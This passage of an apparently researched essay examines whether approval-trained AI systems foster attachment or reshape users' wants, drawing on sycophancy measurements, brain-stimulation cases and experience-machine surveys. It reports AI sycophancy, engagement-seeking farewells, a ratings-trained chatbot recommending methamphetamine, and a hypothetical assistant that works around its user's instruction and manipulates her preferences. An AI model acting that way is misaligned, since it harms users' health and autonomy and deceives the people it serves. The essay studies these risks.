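A company can profit from attachment even if nothing in training rewards a model for producing it. Attached customers keep paying, so managers have a reason to make the product warmer. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but people made those decisions. GPT-4o received no reward for the protests on its behalf, and the protests could influence OpenAI without the model having predicted them.

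The model's own incentive comes from its training reward. Behaviour that raises this reward but that nobody planned, such as the repeated farewells of Meta's chatbot, is therefore better evidence of that incentive than a friendly tone, which a designer may have chosen.

OpenAI's A/B tests of new model versions include usage patterns, so a version that people return to more often has a better chance of release, even if its training never rewarded return visits. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Choosing versions this way is a slow form of the selection that Krueger and colleagues tested. Staff also weigh many other things, but over many models this process could favour those that users become attached to, without anyone intending it.

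Companies also have reasons to limit attachment, including bad publicity and lawsuits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails to discourage the kinds of relationships that users had formed with GPT-4o. A company that cared only about engagement would probably not have added them.

### How laboratories measure flattery and reliance

Since the GPT-4o update, the large laboratories have published more measurements of these behaviours. The most detailed figures from 2026 are in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

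It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's advice, the rate was 18%, compared with 9% when they didn't. A user who argues until the chatbot gives in trains it only if the developer later rewards the reply that ended the argument, but these rates show that ordinary conversations can easily produce such replies.

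Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to create artificial relationship problems, then trained newer models on those problems. A second copy of Claude scored the answers against Anthropic's written principles, so the reward did not come from the user's approval. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models.

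OpenAI's main measure of reliance is a narrower test, introduced in a 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). In the test, a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. The conversations are deliberately hard. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.1 system card that they are usually very long and begin with bad behaviour copied from earlier models. It also added separate measurements from live use to estimate how common the problems are.

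The results since then have been mixed. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in that model on OpenAI's mental-health and emotional measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among users under 18. The test cases were again difficult ones, so the results can't be read as everyday rates. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on user wellbeing comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

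All of these tests score what the model writes. A company can run them before release to catch a model that flatters people or tells them they need no one else. But wording did not predict influence well in the persuasion trials, so a model could pass and still influence its users a great deal. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received advice. That would reveal regret and bad outcomes, but it would reveal a change in what someone wants only if the interviewers had also asked what they wanted beforehand.

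## Brain stimulation and mood: whether satisfaction can be made to last

The stories about electrodes depend on the claim that some current or drug would keep a person satisfied for years. Bostrom's AI chooses electrodes because it is sure they will delight its sponsor. Researchers have been putting electrodes into reward-related parts of animal and human brains since the 1950s, so there is evidence to check that claim against.

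### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds had noticed a rat repeatedly returning to the place in an open field where it had received a current. The experimenters then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it did energetically and persistently. They never definitively verified the electrode's location, but X-rays suggested that the tip was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain. In later experiments, rats chose stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. Olds called such sites "pleasure centers" in a 1956 article, and the name remained in use.

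But pressing a lever shows only that a rat will work for the current. Olds came to doubt the name, and in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that whether pleasure was involved remained an unanswered question.

In 1991 the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested part of the popular story. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so their faces give a rough measure of enjoyment. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, made rats eat at least four times as much as normal. Yet they showed no more enjoyment of sweetness than before, and if anything they gaped more. The current made them pursue food without making it taste better. (It could still have felt pleasant in itself, which this test could not detect.)

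### Wanting and liking

Berridge's explanation is that reward has separable parts. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something, and "wanting" is the pull that draws attention and effort to a reward or a cue for it. The two normally go together, so people mistake one for the other.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two main reward areas never voluntarily ate or pursued any other reward, but they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they feel apathetic about getting them.

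People can also want something without knowing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people more reactive to drug cues. This change can last for months or years after they stop. They want the drug more and more even if they like it less.

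It also seems possible to increase liking directly, though this is harder. Researchers have found "hotspots" in rats' brains, each about a cubic millimetre, where certain drugs intensify enjoyment. One takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a structure at the centre of the reward system. An opioid injected there at least doubles a rat's liking reactions to sugar, while the same kind of injection further back halves them. These experiments measured brief reactions to a taste, so they provide little evidence about whether an animal could be kept content.

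The month-long trial of friendlier chatbots found a similar split, with people's attachment growing while their enjoyment fell.

### People who controlled their own electrodes

In the 1950s and 1960s the American psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients institutionalized for depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. He often gave them a button that switched on the current, and they typically pressed it eagerly. His best-known patient, B-19, was a young man with depression, suicidal thoughts and a history of drug abuse. Heath also hoped to change the man's sexual orientation, an aim that doctors now regard as unethical.

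Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. But he never quoted B-19 as saying that it felt pleasant, and most claims of pleasure in these cases were the experimenters' descriptions of what they saw. The current also made B-19 want sex more, rather than replacing sex, and made him want more stimulation.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of compulsive use. To relieve a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain, doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and given her a dial to adjust the current. She discovered that stimulation produced erotic sensations.

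According to the case report, excerpted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used on the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged someone to limit her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break. Over two years, her compulsive use became associated with anxiety attacks, a feeling of being detached from herself and almost complete inactivity.

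This looks more like craving than contentment. *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, in *Scientific American*, says that activating such sites may not produce pleasure at all, only the craving behind the "manic drive to self-stimulate". But the woman did report erotic sensations, so she probably felt some pleasure, at least early on. The idea that patients in the older cases wanted the stimulation without liking it is also a retrospective interpretation. Nobody asked Heath's patients to rate wanting and liking separately, and the interpretation's main advocates are the scientists who developed the distinction.

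Still, her case is a problem for the assumption that an electrode satisfies the person using it. A machine rewarded for each use of the dial would have earned a high reward, even though on a day when she was begging someone to take the device away, she would not have said she was satisfied.

### Patients whom stimulation made euphoric

Modern deep brain stimulation uses electrodes connected by wires to a battery under the skin. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, for psychiatric conditions. It has occasionally produced the kind of happiness that the thought experiments describe.

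Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
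|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man said he felt as if he were high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level on both scales. The next day he felt fine, but he asked to be "a little happier" for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that a person needs room for natural swings in mood. The man went home and eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

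Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They found nothing intrinsically wrong with using stimulation to make people happier, but thought the lack of evidence of benefit, the risk of severe harm and the high cost counted against it for now.

This is the best evidence that a current can produce intense, reported happiness, and it is hard to explain as craving. But the man experienced 4 volts only during a test, so the case can't show whether his rating of 10 would have lasted a month. The table also shows that the effective voltage range was narrow, since one more volt brought back most of his anxiety.

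Other patients reacted differently to electrodes in the same structure. In 2008 the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues described depressed patients who usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier. The researchers saw no sign of liking during stimulation, though the patients had apparently begun to want things.

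Euphoria can also turn into hostility and suspicion. A woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, at first acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She then bought clothes without restraint. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed that her sons were plotting to take her money. If she had been rating an AI assistant, her ratings would probably have risen sharply and then collapsed.

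The most awkward case for a system judged by approval is a less dramatic one, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was really happy with her stimulator even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms. Her doctors had set out to treat the disorder, and judged by how she said she felt, the treatment had succeeded.

### Does mood drift back?

Even a current that produced real pleasure might stop working because of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's feelings to return towards their usual level after something good or bad happens. The strongest version of this idea is that everyone has a fixed set point to which their happiness always returns.

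The classic evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. The winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 out of 5, hardly above the controls' 3.8, while the paralysed group averaged only about 3.0. That lower score counts against the common claim that the study proves that nothing makes a lasting difference. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so the study could not show anyone returning to an earlier level of happiness.

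Studies that follow the same people for years show that adaptation is common, but they don't support the idea of a set point that nothing can move. In long-running German surveys, people who married became more satisfied with their lives around the wedding, then on average drifted back within a few years. Those who lost their jobs or became disabled often stayed less satisfied for much longer. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their happiness was smaller.

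Money and marriage reach the brain indirectly, and adaptation to drugs may work differently. According to opponent-process theory, which Robinson and Berridge describe, a drug first produces a pleasant process, and the brain counters it with an unpleasant one. With repeated use the first stays the same while the second grows stronger and lasts longer. Suppose a drug adds 4 points to someone's mood and the brain at first subtracts 1. She gains 3. If the opposing process grows to 4, the drug only brings her back to where she started, and when it wears off she is 4 points below. (The numbers are invented.)

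Robinson and Berridge doubt that escaping withdrawal is the main cause of addiction, because many people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. But neither the withdrawal theory nor their own suggests an easy way to keep someone happy. The withdrawal theory says that the pleasure shrinks, while theirs says that wanting grows whether or not the pleasure does.

The evidence for lasting relief from misery is better. ScienceAlert's *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Improves Severe Depression by 70%, Major US Trial Finds* reports on people with a device in the chest that sends regular pulses to a nerve in the neck. The patients had been depressed for 29 years on average. Of the 214 who had active stimulation from the start, about 69% had improved meaningfully on at least one measure after a year. Over 80% of those kept or increased their gains through the second year, so at least 55% of the 214 still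 had a benefit after two years. About one in five had effectively no depressive symptoms by then. The trial had a control group only for the first year, so some of the later improvement might have happened without the stimulation.

These people's mood went from very low to less low. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She thinks the lasting effect has nothing to do with euphoria, and she expects people stimulated in the reward system to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer disagrees, and says his team has never seen mania-like states in patients it stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a major pathway of that system. In any case, successfully treating depression doesn't show that stimulation could raise a healthy person from 0 to plus 10 and keep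 her there.

### A woman who rarely feels bad

Some people seem to be in unusually good spirits all their lives without any device. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a 66-year-old woman in Scotland who needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Her doctors called her talkative, happy and optimistic. She got the lowest possible scores on standard anxiety and depression questionnaires, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

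She had inherited a common variant that makes the enzyme FAAH less active and a rare deletion close to the gene for that enzyme. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the controls' blood, and roughly three times as much of two related substances.

Her case weighs against the idea that high mood must make a person useless. She was fit and active, had raised two children and lived with her husband. But she often forgot words mid-sentence, and she lacked some of the information that pain and fear provide, so she sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh.

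One patient can't establish much about mood. The questionnaires measure anxiety and depression, so an ecstatic person and someone who merely feels fine could both score zero. She had also carried these genes since conception, and changing an adult's brain chemistry might have different effects. Drug companies have tried blocking FAAH in adults, mainly to treat pain, but Habib and colleagues note that recent trials were unsuccessful.

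### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Standard deep brain stimulation runs all day at settings a doctor has chosen. A closed-loop device also records brain activity and changes the current in response. This is the closest existing technology to a machine that monitors someone's mood and acts on her brain to improve it.

Researchers turned to closed-loop devices partly because the two largest randomized trials of standard stimulation for depression found no benefit. In one, 20% of patients responded to real stimulation and 17% to a sham version, according to *Personalized closed loop DBS for severe treatment resistant major depression preliminary findings*, a set of slides from the University of California, San Francisco. Patients may need current in different places and at different times.

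The San Francisco team's first patient, whose case was published in 2021, improved quickly and stayed better. Her device tracked a signal in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, according to *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety*. She was the first to enrol in a trial with 12 places. Patients first spend about ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes, while researchers look for a brain signal that rises with the patient's symptoms and a site where current brings immediate relief. If they find such a site, the patient receives a permanent implant.

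*Closed loop deep brain stimulation for major depression*, Veeva's listing of the trial, says that each patient then gets six weeks each of closed-loop stimulation, no current, and stimulation that follows a sham signal, in random order. The sham-signal condition matters most here because it can show whether responding to the patient's own brain signal does any good beyond the current itself.

| Study | People | Self-adjusting? | Reported results |
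|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, first patient | 1 | Yes | Rapid, sustained improvement |
| San Francisco trial, early results | 4 | Yes | Repeatable immediate relief, and lasting benefit from intermittent current |
| Cambridge and Shanghai | 26 | No, but recorded a signal that could guide such a device | Half improved, including 9 nearly free of symptoms |
| Zhejiang University | 6 | Yes | All improved, 5 in remission |

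The early San Francisco results, including the first patient's, appear in the *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. The 26 patients had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and a nearby region where slow theta waves rose with their anxiety. HealthDay's *Deep brain stimulation shows promise treating depression* reports that nine were nearly free of symptoms. The patients knew that their stimulators were on, and Neuroscience News reported that the results of the blinded part of the trial had not yet been published.

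The newest result comes from a Zhejiang University team, which unveiled its device, DeepAxtiv, on 24 November 2026 and said that patients had improved within one to eight weeks. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and no published paper, and that the team's leader founded the company developing the device. The 83% remission rate in six people is therefore very weak evidence. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a review of the field, mentions an earlier trial of ordinary stimulation in which over 80% of patients responded when everyone knew the current was on. The large blinded trials that followed found no clear difference from the control group.

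#### What the devices optimize, and who decides

Each of these devices tracks a signal that accompanied one patient's symptoms during testing, and none measures happiness. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the principle as delivering current only when that signal indicates that symptoms are worse. A thermostat works the same way, switching the heating on when a room is cold rather than making the room as hot as possible.

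A device that learned which currents lowered the signal most would be more worrying, because the signal is a stand-in for the illness, as a smile is for happiness. Some pattern of current might suppress theta waves without making the patient less anxious, and the device's recorded results would still look excellent. Questionnaires would reveal the problem if the patient still felt bad, but not in a case like that of the woman who was happy with a stimulator that hadn't treated her disorder.

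In the San Francisco trial, researchers choose the site and the signal and adjust the settings. The goal is therefore set by people whose brains the device doesn't affect, a protection that a chatbot trained on its users' ratings lacks. This protection depends on doctors being willing to refuse, as Synofzik did. Frank expects that once stimulation becomes a standard treatment, patients will be able to find a doctor who sets it wherever they like. Patients may also gain some direct control, since Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026) reports on an implant that may let them stimulate their own brains.

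### With surgery, with drugs and with words

Surgeons can produce brief euphoria in some patients and relieve severe depression in others, sometimes for years, but nobody has shown that they can keep a healthy person highly satisfied. An AI attempting this would need an operating theatre, a cooperative surgeon and, at the prices Frank gives, $70,000 to $120,000 per patient, plus a new battery every three to five years. It would also need to find the right spot and voltage for each brain. Bostrom's machine could presumably solve these problems, but it is much less certain to delight its sponsor than the story suggests.

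Drugs are cheaper and easier to get than brain stimulation, though tolerance is a well-known limit on many of them. A chatbot can't supply drugs, but it can recommend them, as one of the models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings did when it advised a recovering user to take methamphetamine. A system that only produces text can therefore affect brain chemistry if users act on what it says.

Words also affect mood directly. Psychotherapy is mostly talk, and it helps many people with depression, so a well-designed chatbot might bring some of them lasting relief. It is far less likely to improve the mood of people who are already well. In the month-long trial of friendlier chatbots, daily conversation did not discernibly improve psychological health.

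Wanting may be easier to produce than lasting satisfaction, so an AI that cannot make its users content might still make them want to come back. Robinson and Berridge report that drug cues, and even vivid mental images of drug-taking, can trigger intense wanting in people with addictions. A notification or a familiar greeting could become a similar cue, though probably a much weaker one.

An AI trained to please people may not need to make them content, since a brief lift in mood is enough to earn a good rating. But people get used to charm too, as they did with the friendly chatbots. A system rewarded for ratings would then have to find new ways to please them or lower their expectations.

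## Surveys and arguments on whether induced satisfaction is good for people

Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example of an AI that makes someone lastingly content by changing her. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. It ends up supporting her old habits. Alice is truly satisfied and endorses the change, though the prospect might have horrified her when she gave the instructions.

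Almost everyone can agree that the assistant harmed her if the food makes her ill, but it is harder to say what, if anything, has gone wrong if she stays well and happy.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain.

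Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. If hedonism is true, nobody has a reason to refuse a machine that gives her more pleasure than real life would. Nozick thought we do have reasons to refuse, one of which is that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

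Nozick assumed that most readers would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and later surveys support him. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter wording and found that 71% preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

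People might refuse to enter the experience machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality, though. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) lists several that critics have proposed. People may doubt that the machine would work, feel responsible for their families, or find the machine's tank horrifying. They may also have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

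In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the question. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the scenario, as quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the staff apologize for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between returning to real life and staying, with no memory of the conversation. One group learned nothing about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the others were told that they were really either prisoners in a maximum-security prison or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

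Weijers asked about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Rowland then changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Plug in, or stay in reality | 16% |
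| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in, or stay in reality | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives such experiences, or don't | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves how well one functions, or don't | 89% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay inside, or return to an unknown real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay inside, or return to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay inside, or return to wealth in Monaco | 50% |
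| Weijers, 77 students | For Boris, a far more enjoyable life inside, or reality | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | For Boris, an equally happy life inside, or reality | 10% |

(Rowland gives Weijers's Boris sample as 82, but 54.5% fits 42 people out of 77, the number in Weijers's own notes.)

Status quo bias probably explains only part of the shift in answers. In an earlier round, Weijers found that 48% of 93 students thought Boris should accept a permanent place in the machine, compared with 60% of 124 when Boris had already spent half his life there. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself may matter more. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Guido Löhr notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it for good. Löhr also reports evidence against the claim that professional philosophers are immune to such biases.

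### What the answers can establish

These surveys refute the idea that nearly everyone rejects the machine no matter how the question is asked. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people already find meaning in simulated experiences. But De Brigard's groups were so small that a single student's answer changes a result by four points, which is as large as the difference between the results for the unknown life and for Monaco.

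Rowland's version is the most informative about hedonism, because it tests whether reality matters when happiness is equal. A hedonist should say it makes no difference which life Boris chooses. The form didn't offer that answer, but only one of the 73 people who chose reality gave it when explaining the choice. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. So most people give reality some weight, but the result doesn't show how much, since even a slight preference would settle a tie. In Weijers's version, about half of the students let greater enjoyment outweigh reality.

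These findings show which considerations influence the majority when they imagine a choice nobody has faced, but they don't show that the majority is right about what is good for people.

The experience machine also differs from most ways an AI could make someone easier to please, because it deceives its users about nearly everything. If an AI led a woman to prefer watching serials to writing her novel, she would still be watching real serials and would know it. Someone could therefore refuse to enter the machine because it is a deception, yet have no objection to the woman's contentment.

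The pills are closer to the case of an AI changing people's brains. The 89% who would take the functioning pill evidently don't object to changing themselves with a drug if it helps them live their actual lives. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, which is more like Muehlhauser's people in jars. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future.

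### The case for contentment

A hedonist can say that Alice is better off because she no longer feels guilty about food. If the change was bad for her, some moment of her life should be worse, and none is. Her earlier self would have been horrified by the change, but she never felt that horror, so it isn't a counterexample.

The usual answer is that some harms are never felt, such as being insulted behind one's back, but intuitions about this are unreliable. Weijers has found that people's general views on whether an event can harm someone who never feels its effects often contradict their judgments about the insult.

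Hedonists can object to some AIs that please people. They count pleasure over a whole life, so they would condemn compulsive use of a brain stimulator that ends in anxiety, or a chatbot that people increasingly want but enjoy less and less. They also count felt pleasure, which a rating may not measure. But if a drug kept the novelist happier for forty years than writing would have, and nobody else suffered for it, a hedonist would have to call it a gain.

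### Earlier wants and later ones

On a preference theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Such a theory seems to handle the experience machine easily, because most people want to write a novel, not just to feel as if they had. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether the theory handles the case so easily. One reason for doubt is that wants can change. If an AI first made someone want only the feeling of having written a novel, the machine would give her exactly what she wanted.

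The theory therefore needs a rule for which of a person's wants count when they change. This is difficult in the case of Derek, the reluctant poet whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), because he longs for a life that he would hate. His case is the reverse of Alice's, since the assistant does what he asked and leaves him miserable.

If earlier wants count, the assistant should make Derek a poet and obey Alice's first instructions. That protects people from having their wants changed, but it also holds a man of fifty to what he wanted at twenty. If later wants count, Derek should keep his present life, which seems right. But then Alice's satisfaction justifies whatever produced it, and the same would be true of any change in wants that lasts.

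Many preference theorists would count only the wants that a person would keep if she were well informed and thought carefully. This helps with Alice if she has forgotten what her doctor told her. It helps less with Derek, who already accepts that poetry may not make him happy and wants it anyway, so reminding him might not change his mind.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarizes Richard Pettigrew's 2019 proposal that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of his past, present and expected future selves. In an invented example that leaves out past selves, suppose Derek now rates a poet's life at +10 but would rate it at −10 if he became a poet, and would rate his ordinary life at 0 both now and later. If his present and future selves get equal weight, the two lives tie at 0, and any extra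 weight on his present self favours the poet's life.

If an assistant could rid Derek of his ambition and make him love his office job, he would rate that life at −5 today, but the contented clerk would rate it at +10. The average is 2.5, which is higher than the score for either of the other lives. Pettigrew was writing about how a person should choose for himself. When a machine can choose which future self will exist and have its preferences counted, the weighting gives the machine a reason to create one that is easy to please, unless the present self's weight is high enough to prevent this.

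Giving all the weight to the past also has a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues model people whose assistants pull them back towards a stored record of their values while society changes. If society moves at a constant speed v, each person ends up trailing it by v × (α + λ) / (λ × w), where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the person learns from her surroundings. If λ is 0.1 and w is 0.05, she trails by 20v with no pull and by 120v with a pull of 0.5.

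The model assumes that the values which suit current conditions serve people best, so it also assumes that people are worse off when their values lag behind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) around such adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get without her noticing. He distinguished them from preferences she deliberately changes to match what she can have, and from those that change because she has tried the alternatives and learned from them. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old want returns once she can satisfy it.

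Satisfaction can be an unreliable measure of how well off people are, because people with very little may be satisfied with it, a problem known as adaptive preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they will take and how readily they obey. If a woman asks for little because she has never been allowed more, her contentment is poor evidence that she has enough.

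The grapes were already out of the fox's reach. An AI could put an option out of someone's reach, or persuade them that it was. Suppose an assistant spends months telling the novelist how few books find a publisher, and she stops writing and settles for serials. Elster's mark suggests testing her contentment by offering her a free month and an interested editor. If she starts writing again, her contentment was probably sour grapes. If she doesn't, the test doesn't show whether she has learned something about herself or the assistant has changed her more deeply than disappointment would.

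Adapting one's preferences to circumstances isn't always a fault. Someone who can no longer walk may come to care more about music than hiking, and it would be cruel to call that a distortion.

### Consent and the manner of change

Perhaps the fault lies in how the change happened rather than where it led. Alice told her assistant to refuse her, and it worked around the instruction. If she had asked a therapist to help her stop worrying about food, the same peace of mind would have been her own doing. This view explains why people object to covert steering even when it turns out well. On this view, the patient who asked Synofzik to leave his stimulator set "a little happier" also had a serious claim, and his doctor needed a reason to refuse him.

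But consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that certain experiences change what a person cares about in ways she can't grasp beforehand. Derek could be well informed when he consents to a poet's life and still not understand what he is choosing.

People can also fail to notice that there is an influence to consent to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three language models discussed dilemmas with people, made no recommendations and left the decisions to them. The participants' average priorities still shifted, at least temporarily, towards more personal concerns, and their favourable ratings of the models did not reflect the shift.

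*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) responds by raising the standard of proof as a system's power over preferences grows. What people buy or click on is then weaker evidence of their welfare, so the paper calls for disclosure, endorsement on reflection, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and separate measures of wellbeing. Being able to reverse the change would help Derek, who would gladly go back, but not Alice, because she would be deciding after the change had already made her like it.

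### Goods that people can stop wanting

An objective-list theory holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship, health and achievement are common candidates, and Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine read like part of such a list. Of these views, only this one directly implies that a contented, well-informed and fully consenting person can be missing something. For example, the novelist who settled for serials has lost an achievement, even if she never thinks of it again.

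Most lists also include pleasure, so they don't automatically settle Derek's case. His misery has to be weighed against the value of his poems. Rowland describes a view on which pleasure outweighs the other goods, and thinks that many people hold it. This view would explain why so many more of De Brigard's students said they would stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

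But someone has to write the list, and few people would want an AI company to decide, for example, that they should write novels. Using the list only as a check would be less intrusive. Researchers could record whether users still see their friends, sleep and finish what they start. If users did so less while ratings rose, researchers could treat that as a warning, without training the system to push anyone towards these things.

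### Telling a teacher from a manipulator

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to judge an AI's influence without first settling which theory of wellbeing is true. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It mustn't cause too much conflict between her passing wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
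- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences mustn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It mustn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that undermines a person's ability to recognize, inspect, contest or redirect it.

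A good mathematics tutor should meet any usable criteria, while a system that turns its user into a yes-man should not, and Alice falls somewhere between the two.

| Criterion | Good tutor | Alice's assistant | Maker of a yes-man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | May fail | Passes once she stops worrying | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Fails, unless the baseline is as bad |
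| Epistemic integrity | Passes | Fails if she now underrates the risk | Passes if it tells the truth |
| Empowerment | Passes | Unclear | Fails |
| Ability to contest | Passes | Fails if it hides what it is doing | Fails |

Endorsement distinguishes almost no good preference changes from bad ones, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences a person ends up with, and a yes-man endorses everything. Coherence can even favour bad changes, since a fanatic may have no inner conflict, while education often creates it, as when a student learns how farmers produce the meat she enjoys.

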